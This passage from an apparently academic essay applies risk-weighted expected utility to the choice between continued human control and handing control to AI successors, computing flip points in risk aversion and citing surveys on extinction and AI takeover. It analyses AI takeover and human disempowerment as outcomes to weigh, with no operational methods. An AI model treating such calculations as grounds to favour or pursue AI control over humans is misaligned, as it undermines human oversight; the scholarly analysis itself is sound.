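The order has changed. A suffering world that would have happened anyway now counts as 0, the same as a flourishing world that would have happened anyway. It ranks above an empty world that replaces a modest future. At $k=2$ the difference that succession makes is worth

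$$-100+90\times0.97^2+10\times0.59^2+90\times0.30^2=-3.7$$

Human control is the baseline, so it scores 0, which is higher than succession's score. In the original model, which ranked whole worlds, succession scored higher at the same $k$, by 15.3 to 7.4.

This happens because the baseline no longer carries any risk. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, calls a status quo "flat" if it has a single certain value, and notes that anyone who cares about making a difference assumes a flat one by definition. In the running model, human control is not flat, because it has a 10% chance of an empty world and a 2% chance of a suffering one. But someone who measures everything from human control never counts those risks against it.

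If succession is the baseline instead, human control scores −44.1 and succession wins with 0. Each option wins when it is the baseline, and it isn't obvious which one should be. Human control is the status quo, but if AI companies are already on course to hand over control, succession is what will happen if nobody intervenes.

St Jules's main objection to such rules, in *Better difference-making views* (2024), is this kind of favouritism. An impartial person who cares only about consequences has no reason to treat an option as special because it involves doing nothing. The favouritism can even lead people to reject an option that is better in every respect that REU recognises. In one of St Jules's examples, two options each have a 50% chance of avoiding a tornado, and each succeeds in exactly the cases where the other fails. If avoiding the tornado is worth 1 and $k=2$, switching from the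 default to the other option is worth $-1+2\times0.25=-0.5$, although both offer the same chances. Even if the other option were better by 0.4 in every case, switching would still be worth −0.1.

Matching the two options by luck, as the table does, prevents this mistake, and St Jules suggests it as one repair. The default still has an advantage, as the scores of −3.7 and −44.1 show. If the two options' luck were unrelated, succession would score −17.7 against a human-control baseline, and human control would score −58.1 against a succession baseline.

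St Jules also suggests measuring the difference in both directions and subtracting. With the luck lined up, succession scores $-3.7-(-44.1)=40.4$, so it wins whichever option is the default. It also scores 40.4 with unrelated luck. Both scores are exactly twice succession's lead in expected utility, 20.2, because an improvement with probability $p$ gets a weight of $p^2$ when measured in one direction and $1-(1-p)^2$ in the other, and these add up to $2p$. At $k=2$, treating the two options symmetrically therefore removes the risk aversion along with the bias.

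Someone who doesn't judge acts only by their consequences may want to keep the baseline. Handing over control would impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, and those who did it might be answerable to them for any harm, measured against the future they would otherwise have had. This is close to Knutsson's objection to endangering some people for the benefit of others. But it is an argument about responsibility and gives no reason to think that human control leads to better worlds.

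## How steep the risk function is, and what shape it has

In the running model, succession wins at $k=2$ and human control wins at $k=3$. Whether that difference matters depends on how much caution each exponent represents and whether a single exponent can describe a person's attitude to risk.

### What an exponent means in ordinary choices

For a person with exponent $k$, a chance $p$ of something worth 100, with nothing otherwise, has an REU of $100p^k$. That person would swap the chance for a guaranteed $100p^k$.

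| Chance of 100 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 50 | 35.4 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 80 | 71.6 | 64 | 51.2 |
| 99% | 99 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 97.0 |

Pettigrew describes $k=1.5$ as moderate risk aversion, which seems fair. It is harder to imagine anyone with $k=3$. Such a person would take a 10% chance of a prize over a sure thing only if the prize were more than a thousand times as good. Yet they would give up only 3 units to turn a 99% chance of 100 units into a certainty, while an expected-utility maximiser would give up 1.

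When the exponent $k$ is a whole number, a gamble's REU is the average of the worst result from $k$ independent runs of the gamble. This is because the chance that all $k$ runs reach a given level is the chance that one run does, raised to the power $k$. A person with $k=2$ therefore values succession as if history would run twice and they would get the worse of the two outcomes.

Attitudes to risk matter most for large, one-off choices. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares a sure gain of 4 with a coin flip for 10 or nothing. At $k=2$ one flip is worth 2.5, so the sure gain is better. But a hundred flips together are worth about 472, more than the 400 from a hundred sure gains, because the flips will almost certainly total close to 500. Two people with different attitudes to risk could therefore make the same decisions about a long series of small bets and still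 disagree about AI succession.

### What experiments have measured

Experimenters often ask people for *certainty equivalents*, the sure amounts that they value as much as given lotteries. *Theory as data compression* (2026) sets out the usual model. For a chance $p$ of winning $x$ and otherwise a smaller amount $z$, the predicted certainty equivalent is

$$ce=v^{-1}\big[w(p)\,v(x)+(1-w(p))\,v(z)\big]$$

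where $v$ is the value of money and $w$ is the probability weighting function, which does the same job as $r$.

The choice of lotteries affects what an experiment can reveal. Suppose somebody values an even chance of \$100 or nothing at \$35. They might have $k=1.5$ and value every dollar equally, or they might be an expected-utility maximiser for whom money has diminishing value, with $v(x)=x^{2/3}$. Both would give identical answers for every lottery with a single prize, since both value a chance $p$ of \$100 at $100p^{1.5}$. An even chance of \$100 or \$50 separates them, because the first person values it at about \$68 and the second at about \$74. *Theory as data compression* argues that a model can seem better supported than its rivals because the experiment's lotteries gave it more room to fit the data.

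The best-known measurements come from Tversky and Kahneman, who used the function

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) reports fitted values of $\gamma$ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With $\gamma=0.61$, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of 5.5%, a 50% chance gets 42% and a 99% chance gets 91%. The curve has an *inverse-S* shape, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between.

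No single exponent reproduces that curve. Matching its weight for a 10% chance requires $k=0.73$, which is risk-seeking. A 50% chance requires 1.25, an 80% chance requires 2.2 and a 99% chance requires 9.2. A person who fits the curve is therefore much more cautious than Pettigrew's moderate example about losing a near-certainty, but risk-seeking about long shots.

Drazen Prelec proposed another widely used form in 1998:

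$$w(p)=\exp\big[-\gamma(-\ln p)^{\theta}\big]$$

*Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (2026) points out that this becomes the power function $p^\gamma$ when $\theta=1$ and has an inverse-S shape when $\theta$ is below 1. *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes* (2016) refers to ample experimental evidence for curves that are partly concave and partly convex, and uses $\theta=0.65$ with $\gamma=1$ as its example.

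Individuals also differ widely in how they weight small probabilities. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) extends the curves that Gonzalez and Wu fitted in 1999 down to a one-in-a-million chance. The median curve multiplies that chance by about 2,000, and the most extreme participant's curve by about 30,000. These figures are extrapolations, because researchers have not measured weights for probabilities below 1%.

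Random variation can also look like a consistent attitude. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) considers people whose weighting varies from one question to the next but is equally likely to fall on either side of expected utility. Tests that ask for valuations can still show a systematic departure from expected utility. For example, if $\theta$ in Prelec's curve is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, the weight of a 5% chance is either 9.0% or 2.4%. The average is 5.7%, which looks like a tendency to overweight small chances.

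Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from laboratory and field studies that most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations. They warn that it can be hard to tell whether someone is deliberately weighting a probability or misjudging it. For AI succession, the experiments are most useful as a check on what counts as ordinary caution. On a coin flip, both Tversky and Kahneman's curve and Gonzalez and Wu's median curve correspond to a $k$ of about 1.2. But the experiments mostly involve people's choices about modest sums of their own money, so they can't show how cautious someone ought to be when everyone's future is at stake.

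### Two functions that agree on a coin flip

Two convex risk functions can give opposite verdicts even though both are cautious throughout. With a power function, most of the caution comes from giving little weight to small chances of very good outcomes. At $k=2$, a 1% chance of the best outcome gets a weight of 0.01%, while a 1% chance of the worst outcome gets 1.99%.

Another family of functions puts the caution at the other end:

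$$r(x)=1-(1-x)^a,\qquad 0<a<1$$

These functions are *bottom-heavy*. A probability $p$ of the worst outcome gets weight $1-r(1-p)=p^a$, which is $p^{a-1}$ times the probability itself. That multiplier grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. With $a=1/3$, a 1% chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of 21.5%, and a one-in-a-million chance gets 1%, ten thousand times its probability. For the same $a$, the weight of a small chance of the best outcome is reduced only to about a third of its probability.

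A person with $a=1/3$ values a coin flip for 100 at $100\,(1-0.5^{1/3})\approx20.6$, as does a person with a power function and $k=2.28$. Someone who tested both with coin flips would conclude that they had the same attitude to risk, but they disagree in the running model.

| | Human control | Succession | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power function, k = 2.28 | 5.3 | 9.6 | Succession |
| Bottom-heavy function, a = 1/3 | −15.6 | −16.2 | Human control |

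Both functions agree at 0.5, so they give succession's 50% chance of flourishing the same weight, but they differ on the rest of the comparison. Succession loses 6.5 points under the power function and 9.7 under the bottom-heavy one because its chance of suffering is three percentage points higher. Human control's 20% chance of flourishing instead of a modest future adds 2.3 points under the power function and 6.5 under the bottom-heavy one. The modest future's advantage over an empty world shrinks from 7.5 points under the power function to 5.1 under the bottom-heavy one, which helps succession, but not enough to keep it ahead.

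With the bottom-heavy function, risks that both options share also affect the comparison. With a power function, the 2% chance of suffering that both options carry cancels out. With $a=1/3$, removing it from both and rescaling the rest gives human control 11.9 and succession −10.1, which widens human control's lead from 0.6 points to 22. To a person with this function, creating a small risk of the worst outcome is far worse than adding to an existing one. If human control already carries some risk of astronomical suffering, they have much less reason to object to succession.

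### Extra weight at both extremes

Buchak's theory also allows inverse-S risk functions. Applying the measured curves to whole futures goes well beyond the evidence behind them, but it shows how the shape affects the verdicts.

| Risk function | Weight of a 1% chance of the worst | Weight of a 1% chance of the best | Human control | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, γ = 0.61 | 8.8% | 5.5% | 17.4 | 21.4 |
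| Prelec, θ = 0.65, γ = 1 | 4.9% | 6.7% | 23.1 | 32.0 |
| Gonzalez and Wu, median | 14.7% | 9.3% | 14.1 | 17.3 |

Succession wins with all three curves, even though they give more weight to a 1% chance of suffering than a power function with $k=2$ or $k=3$ would. Succession's 50% chance of flourishing gets a weight of at least 42% with these curves, compared with 25% with the power function at $k=2$.

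In the article on charitable giving, Buchak distinguishes *existential insurance*, which makes a terrible event less likely, from an *existential lottery ticket*, which makes a wonderful event more likely. A steady programme makes things slightly better in ordinary circumstances. Suppose a terrible event (worth −100) and a wonderful one (worth 100) each have a 2% chance, and the world is otherwise worth 0. The insurance lowers the chance of the terrible event to 1%, the lottery ticket raises the chance of the wonderful event to 3%, and the steady programme adds just over 1 unit if neither happens. Each raises expected utility by 1 unit, but they raise REU by different amounts.

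| Programme | Power, k = 2.28 | Bottom-heavy, a = 1/3 | Tversky and Kahneman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 2.23 | 5.60 | 4.05 |
| Steady | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Lottery ticket | 0.02 | 0.34 | 1.97 |

A person with either convex function prefers insurance to steady improvement, and steady improvement to lottery tickets. A person with the inverse-S curve prefers both insurance and lottery tickets to steady improvement, so they might work hard to prevent astronomical suffering and also support AI succession for a tiny chance of a magnificent future.

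### Who should set the steepness

Rationality permits many attitudes to risk, so someone whose choice affects only their own future can use their own attitude. But a decision about AI succession also affects everyone else.

#### Buchak's default

Buchak's principle is that when you choose for someone else, you should use their own attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Pettigrew thought this too strong. Buchak imagines driving a carpool and finding that the seatbelts in the back don't work. You would need everyone's permission to drive them anyway, but you wouldn't need permission to stop and fix the belts and make everyone late, even if it turned out that they would all have preferred to go without. Tastes have no similar default. If you are buying ice cream for a friend, a vague memory that they once chose vanilla is reason enough to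 buy vanilla.

Future people cannot tell us their attitudes to risk, and they have not authorised us to decide for them. Buchak concludes that decisions that mainly affect them should be very risk-avoidant. In an example about climate policy, free industry gives future people a 5% chance of −10,000 and a 95% chance of 500, while limits on emissions give them a 1% chance of −10,000 and a 99% chance of 0. Free industry has the higher expected utility, −25 against −100. At $k=2.5$ the limits rank higher, with −248 against −764, and they already rank higher at $k=1.2$.

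The case for caution is weaker in the running model, because the possible gain is as large as the possible loss. Buchak tentatively suggests that a reasonable person could care about the worse half of outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more. At five times, $r(0.5)=1/6$, which gives a power function with $k$ of about 2.58, and succession still wins narrowly, by 4.2 to 3.5. Human control wins at $k=3$, but that is more cautious than Buchak's suggested limit.

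But that limit fixes only one point on the curve. A bottom-heavy function with $r(0.5)=1/6$ has $a\approx0.26$, and human control then wins, −26.3 to −28.8. Buchak might call this function unreasonable, since it gives 30% of the weight to the worst 1% of outcomes, but comparing the two halves doesn't rule it out.

Buchak formally defines the default as taking, at each probability, the lowest value that any reasonable risk function gives. If the power function and the bottom-heavy one were the only reasonable functions, the default would follow the power function below 0.5 and the bottom-heavy one above it. Succession would then win again, scoring −28.8 against −30.1. The combined curve would not be convex, because its slope drops at 0.5, although Buchak tentatively assumes that the default is convex. Being "as cautious as reason allows" therefore gives no definite verdict until we specify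 which shapes are reasonable.

Buchak notes that the ratio of five roughly matches the result of Nord's 1993 study of hypothetical medical choices. But Nord measured how much people favour the worse-off half of a group, not the worse half of the possible outcomes. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) argues that taking risks for others and distributing benefits among them are closely connected. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that an earlier argument by Buchak linking the two leads to choices that everyone affected would reject.

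#### Averaging the attitudes of those affected

Pettigrew prefers a weighted average of the risk functions of everyone affected, with extra weight for the more cautious. REU is linear in $r$, so averaging people's risk functions also averages the values they give each option. Suppose a group of eight has the same split as Pettigrew's climbers, with five people at $k=1$ and three at $k=3$. With equal weights, succession scores 27.5 and human control 16.1. For human control to score higher, each cautious person would need about ten times the weight of each of the others.

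Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that the cautious should count for more at all. Many people feel that the climbing leader should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to impose serious risks of harm without consent explains this intuition more naturally, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. It would also explain why it seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash without knowing their attitude to risk, since a raffle can't hurt anyone. Pettigrew has to restrict the principle to choices involving harm to get the same answer. If Kowalczyk and Venkatesh are right, the intuition about the climbers comes from a concern about consent and gives us no reason to use a higher $k$.

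They mention two more even-handed methods: averaging all reasonable attitudes equally, and preferring an option only if it ranks higher under every reasonable attitude. The second method would give no verdict in the running model if both functions that meet Buchak's limit are reasonable.

Another difficulty is that the decision can change which attitudes to risk exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent choosing between a suburb, where their child would grow up cautious, and a city centre, where a different child would grow up bold. Either child has an even chance of a happy or an unhappy life, but the suburb is slightly more pleasant. Suppose a happy life is worth 100, an unhappy one 0, and the suburb adds 2 to either. If the cautious child has $k=2$ and the bold one $k=0.5$, and we judge each option by the attitude of the child it produces, the suburb is worth 27 and the city about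 71. The parent would then have to choose the city, although the suburb offers the same chances of slightly better lives.

AI succession would make this problem worse, because developers might be able to choose their AIs' attitudes to risk. If each future were evaluated by its inhabitants' attitudes, developers could strengthen the case for succession just by making their AIs fond of risk.

#### People who may never exist

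Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that respect for other people's risk attitudes cannot support a high $k$ for the long-run future. The argument starts from the choice of whether to add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then apply the risk function to the totals, or to find each person's REU and add those up.

An example in the working-paper version, Mogensen (2022), shows the difference. Two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, each have a welfare of 5. A coin flip would give one 11 and the other 0. The flip is certain to raise the total from 10 to 11, so anyone who applies a risk function to totals prefers it, whatever the function's shape. But if both people have $k=2$, the flip is worth only $0.25\times11=2.75$ to each. These values add up to 5.5, compared with 10 without the flip. Mogensen thinks that if we care about their attitudes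 to risk out of respect for them, we should not impose a gamble that both would refuse.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Utilitarianism and risk*, replies that our choice of risk function is all we need to justify to the people affected. Utilitarianism specifies that we should value total welfare, but not how to pursue it under uncertainty, so these people's attitudes to risk can settle this without changing what we value. Mogensen finds this unconvincing in cases like the coin flip, where every risk function would permit the choice that both people oppose, because it would be little comfort to them that we used their own attitude.

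If respect does require adding up individual REUs, there is a problem when some people might not exist. A person has no welfare level in outcomes where they are never born, so their REU across all outcomes is undefined. We could give non-existence a welfare of 0, but Mogensen finds it no more credible that a non-existent person has a welfare level than that logic has a temperature.

Another repair is to calculate each person's REU assuming a particular population exists, add these up for each population, and then apply the risk function across populations. Mogensen tests this on two options, each with three equally likely states.

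| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option G | Afryea 4, Csaba 0 | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0, Csaba 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 10 |
| Option H | Afryea 4, Csaba 0 | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0, Csaba 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 10, Csaba 1 |

Option H only adds a life worth living to G in state 3, so it should not be worse than G. Under G, every state has a different population, with totals of 4, 10 and 10, so at $k=2$ G is worth $4+6\times(2/3)^2=6.67$. Under H, states 2 and 3 contain the same three people, so the method combines those states. Within them, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 2.5 per person, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.25. Their total is 5.25, so H is worth $4+1.25\times(2/3)^2=4.56$. The method ranks H below G because it applies the risk function twice, first to each person and then to the populations.

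Mogensen thinks it could be reasonable to restrict the principle to people who are certain to exist. For AI succession, the principle would then cover only the risks that people alive now face to their own lives. Anyone using a high $k$ on behalf of all the humans and AIs who might come later would need a reason other than respect for their attitudes to risk.

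## The thresholds at which the preference flips

Nobody has established how cautious a person should be on everyone else's behalf, or how likely each kind of future is. But we can work out how far any one of these inputs would have to move to change the verdict. Two people who disagree about AI succession may then find that they only need to settle whether, say, its chance of ending in a suffering world is above or below 4%.

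### The simplest tie

Suppose human control is certain to lead to a modest future worth $m$. Suppose also that succession leads to a flourishing future worth $G$ with probability $q$, a suffering world worth $-h$ with probability $s$, and an empty world worth 0 otherwise.

To find the REU of succession, start from the worst value, $-h$. There is a chance of $1-s$ of at least an empty world, which is an improvement of $h$, and a chance of $q$ of a further improvement of $G$:

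$$REU(\text{succession})=-h+h\,r(1-s)+G\,r(q)$$

A sure thing has an REU equal to its value, so the options tie when

$$m=G\,r(q)-h\,[1-r(1-s)]$$

The first term on the right is the value of flourishing multiplied by its weight as the best outcome. In the second term, $1-r(1-s)$ is the weight of the suffering world as the worst outcome, and $h$ is how bad that world is. The empty world has no term because its value is 0. If $m$ exceeds the right-hand side, human control ranks higher.

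With the running model's figures for succession ($G=h=100$, $q=0.50$ and $s=0.05$), the terms are as follows.

| | Flourishing term | Suffering term | Value of m at the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| k = 2 | 25 | 9.8 | 15.3 |
| k = 3 | 12.5 | 14.3 | −1.8 |

An expected-utility maximiser would give up a guaranteed future worth 44 for succession, while a person with $k=2$ would keep one worth 16. If the guaranteed future is worth 10, the preference flips at a $k$ of about 2.26.

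When $s$ is small and $r$ is a power function, the condition is close to

$$m\approx G\,q^k-k\,h\,s$$

Raising $k$ from 1 to 3 roughly triples the suffering term. It also divides the flourishing term by four, because $q$ is one half.

The condition also gives the increase in the chance of flourishing needed to offset a higher chance of suffering. If the chance of suffering under succession rises from 5% to 6%, the chance of flourishing has to rise by 1 percentage point at $k=1$, 1.9 points at $k=2$ and 3.3 points at $k=3$ to keep succession's REU the same. These figures do not depend on any assumption about human control, so people who disagree about how well humans would govern themselves can still agree on them.

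### Flip points in risk aversion

In the running model human control is a gamble too, with its own chances of flourishing and suffering. Succession's lead over it is

$$100\times0.50^k-10\times0.88^k-90\times0.20^k-h\,(0.98^k-0.95^k)$$

The first three terms give succession's lead if a suffering world were no worse than an empty one. The last term subtracts the loss from its greater chance of suffering. With $h=100$, the lead is 20.2 at $k=1$, 7.9 at $k=2$ and −3.4 at $k=3$. It reaches zero at $k \approx 2.65$, where both options are worth about 3.2. This flip point changes a lot when other parts of the model change.

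| Version of the model | Flip point in k |
|---|---|
| Suffering world worth −500 | 1.37 |
| Human control guarantees a modest future worth 10 | 2.26 |
| Running model | 2.65 |
| Modest future worth 0 | 3.36 |
| Suffering probabilities added to the empty world | 4.03 |
| Modest future worth 0, and suffering probabilities added to the empty world | None: succession always wins |

The last row shows that the case for human control depends on its higher chance of a modest future and its lower chance of a suffering world. If only one of these advantages disappears, human control still ranks higher given enough caution. If both disappear, human control has a 20% chance of flourishing and succession has a 50% chance, with nothing of value otherwise, so succession ranks higher at every $k$.

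The first row uses Greenblatt's suggestion that the worst experiences might be five times as bad as the best are good. If the suffering world is that bad, even the moderate caution Pettigrew describes ($k=1.5$) is enough to favour human control.

### One input at a time

The next table shows the value of one other input at which the options tie when $k$ is fixed, with the rest of the running model unchanged. When a probability changes, the chance of an empty world under succession changes to compensate. Any change in the severity of suffering applies to both options.

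| Input | Value in the model | Tie at k = 1 | Tie at k = 2 | Tie at k = 3 | Succession wins if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of suffering under succession | 5% | 25% | 9.2% | 3.8% | Lower |
| Chance of flourishing under succession | 50% | 30% | 41% | 54% | Higher |
| Severity of the suffering world, h | 100 | 773 | 236 | 59 | Lower |
| Value of the modest future, m | 10 | 39.7 | 20.7 | 4.9 | Lower |

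The following calculation checks one entry, the highest chance of suffering $s$ at which succession still matches human control when $k=2$. Human control is worth 7.4 and succession's flourishing term is 25, so the suffering term can be at most 17.6. At that limit $(1-s)^2=0.824$, so $s$ is about 9.2%.

At $k=1$ succession would still win if its chance of suffering were nearly five times as high. At $k=3$ human control wins narrowly. Succession would win if its chance of suffering were 3% instead of 5%, or if its chance of flourishing were 55% instead of 50%. Few people could defend estimates that precise, so a person with $k=3$ who trusts the model only roughly should treat the two options as close.

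The limit on the chance of suffering would vary even more with $k$ if human control guaranteed a modest future worth 10. The limit would then be 40% at $k=1$, 7.8% at $k=2$ and 0.8% at $k=3$. In the running model, human control is also risky, so it too loses value as $k$ rises, which offsets part of succession's loss.

The preference also depends on how much a flourishing future is worth. Human control wins if that value, under both options, is below 32.7 at $k=1$, 62.5 at $k=2$ or 129 at $k=3$, so a person with $k=3$ would choose succession if the best futures were about 30% better than the model assumes. Human control could also win with a higher chance of flourishing, which would need to be 42% at $k=1$ or 36% at $k=2$, with the increase taken from the chance of a modest future. At $k=2$, succession would still lead by 15.3 to 11.3 if human control's chance of suffering were cut from 2%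 to zero.

Changing inputs one at a time can make a verdict look safer than it is. At $k=2$, succession still wins if only its chance of suffering rises to 7%, or if only its chance of flourishing falls to 45%. If both change, it loses 6.7 to 7.4. A pessimist about AI is likely to change both together, so a sensitivity test should include plausible combinations as well as single changes.

### Caution that does not come from risk aversion

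A person with $k=1$ is not risk-averse in Buchak's sense, but will still choose human control if they assign a suffering world a utility below −773. Below that value, the extra 3% chance of suffering under succession lowers expected utility by more than the 23.2 points that succession gains elsewhere. Someone who thinks extreme suffering is ten times as bad as flourishing is good would therefore choose human control on expected utility alone.

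So we can't infer a person's risk function from their refusal of succession. Suppose one person has $k=3$ and values a suffering world at −100, while another has $k=1$ and values it at −1,000. Both choose human control. The first values it at 1.7 and succession at −1.8, and the second values them at 6.8 and 0. We could distinguish the two people by offering a choice between a modest future for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of flourishing and a 70% chance of an empty world. The first would take the modest future because they value the gamble at only 2.7, while the second would take the gamble because they value it at 30.

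Because of this difference, an argument that humanity should maximise expected utility would persuade only the first, while evidence that the worst AI-run worlds would be only mildly bad could persuade either of them.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a cautious verdict without a rank-dependent rule. It models a benevolent planner who decides whether to develop AI that can do all economically valuable work. Such AI could bring very fast growth, but it could also take over and cause human extinction. If the planner cannot reduce the extinction risk to zero, they may prefer not to develop the AI. In the model, this result reverses only if the benefit people get from consumption can grow without limit.

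The tie condition shows why a limit on that benefit matters. With no chance of suffering and $k=1$, it reduces to $q=m/G$. Suppose abundance could make people's future at most 25% better than the one they would have without it. Then $q$ must be at least 80%, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 20%. At $k=2$ the highest acceptable risk falls to about 11%. If $G$ has no limit, it can be large enough to justify almost any risk. Growiec and Prettner call their planner risk-averse, but they mean that extra consumption adds less and less utility. They also measure welfare by what happens to humans, so thriving AI successors would not compensate for extinction.

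### When the modest future is too small to matter

In the running model, the modest future is worth a tenth as much as the flourishing one. This may favor human control far too much if value grows in proportion to the number of happy lives. If a modest future had the same population as Pettigrew's long happy future, and equally good lives, but lasted ten thousand years instead of a billion, it would be worth 0.001 on a scale where the long future is worth 100.

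Setting $m$ to 0 raises the flip point from 2.65 to about 3.36, so a person with $k=3$ now prefers succession. The modest future still has a probability of 0.68, but a person who measures value by scale barely distinguishes it from an empty world. Human control's remaining advantage is its smaller chance of suffering, and a person must be more cautious for that to outweigh its lower chance of flourishing.

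The opposite assumption favours human control. Someone who thinks a good human civilisation on Earth already achieves much of what makes a future valuable might set $m$ at 40. This is just above the threshold of 39.7, so human control wins even at $k=1$. A person's view on whether value keeps growing with scale can therefore settle the verdict even if they have no risk aversion.

### Survey estimates of very good and very bad outcomes

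Surveys might help fill in the probabilities. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked respondents to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the results for all five.

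| Long-run effect on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, for instance much greater flourishing | 23% | 10% |
| Mostly good | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Mostly bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, for instance extinction | 9% | 5% |

Taken at face value, the typical answers about extremely good outcomes fall below all three thresholds for flourishing (30%, 41% and 54%). If succession had a 23% chance of flourishing and no chance of suffering, it would still lose at $k=1$, with a score of 23.0 to 24.8, and also at $k=2$ and $k=3$. But individual researchers disagree widely. Half gave 10% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 36% for the mean to reach 23%. Some researchers' answers are therefore above the 30% threshold at $k=1$, and others are below it.

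For extremely bad outcomes, the respondents' median probability of 5% falls between the suffering thresholds for $k=3$ (3.8%) and $k=2$ (9.2%). Their mean of 9% is just below the $k=2$ threshold. Grace and colleagues report that 38% of respondents gave at least 10%, which puts them above that threshold. More direct questions about extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment, raised the share who gave more than 10% to between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording.

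Other groups gave very different answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, gave a median of 0.38%. AI experts gave 3%, and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers that 59 people gave in February 2026, before a meeting on existential security. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a mean of 50.5% at a Harvard event before the discussion started.

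| Group | Bad outcome in the question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Existential-risk specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 4.75% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
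| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | Mean 50.5% |

These answers fall on both sides of every suffering threshold in the running model. Individual answers vary even more than the group averages. A reader commenting on the safety leaders' survey notes that the middle 90% of the tournament's forecasts ran from under one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

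Much of the difference between groups comes from who took part, because people who attend a meeting on existential security, or an evening event about whether AI will destroy humanity, tend to be worried already. The Harvard researchers also say that differences in wording and the progress of AI since 2023 may help explain their audience's higher estimates.

#### What the surveys leave out

This kind of survey covers what happens to humanity, so even a perfect one would not supply the model's probabilities. If AIs replaced humans and lived magnificent lives, the researchers' survey would count that future as extremely bad because humans would be extinct. Faggella, who wants AI to carry consciousness further than humans can, would count it as flourishing. Someone who thought those AIs felt nothing would call it an empty world.

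Permanent disempowerment is also close to the definition of AI succession. To that extent, the safety leaders were estimating how likely succession is, while the model needs an estimate of how succession would turn out. Some noticed the problem. One thought permanent disempowerment was fairly likely but not necessarily bad. Another did not count a future in which humans deliberately empower a successor species that keeps many of our values.

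Extinction estimates are also a poor guide to the probability of suffering. If a person thinks succession has a 25% chance of ending terribly for humanity, about 15% of those terrible futures would have to be suffering worlds to reach the 3.8% threshold, and about 37% to reach the 9.2% threshold. None of these surveys collected estimates of that share.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that human extinction would be about 25% likely after a takeover, and that about half of the people alive would die on average. He expects most of the deaths to come from the takeover itself or from industrial expansion, and thinks it unlikely that AIs would actively want to kill people. If AIs ended up with strange goals about humans, he thinks the result could be "somewhat net negative universes", but probably much less bad than suffering produced on purpose.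 This would lower $h$. At $k=3$, succession wins if suffering worlds are worth −50, though only by 0.8 points.

The few estimates of how likely a worse-than-empty world is also disagree. Soares thought such worlds unlikely under misaligned superintelligence. A reader who objected put the chance at 30%, which would exceed even the $k=1$ threshold if all those worlds were as bad as −100. Both were guessing, so their disagreement reflects how little anyone knows about this probability, which affects a cautious person's choice more than any other input.

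#### How seriously to take the numbers

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking AI researchers for such probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. In the summer of 2024, they surveyed 4,260 researchers and asked what one thing about AI worried each person most. Only 3% named existential risk, while about 11% named malicious use.

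That result is consistent with a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, because a person can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry more about a harm that seems almost certain. But it suggests that many researchers who give a number for extinction have not made the subject a priority, and that their answers may be less carefully considered than two-digit percentages make them look.

A threshold is useful even to people who distrust exact probabilities, because they only need to judge whether the probability is above or below it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey that asked for a similar judgment. Most of the national security experts surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. They were judging a race between countries, and a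 person could tolerate a very different level of risk for AI succession.

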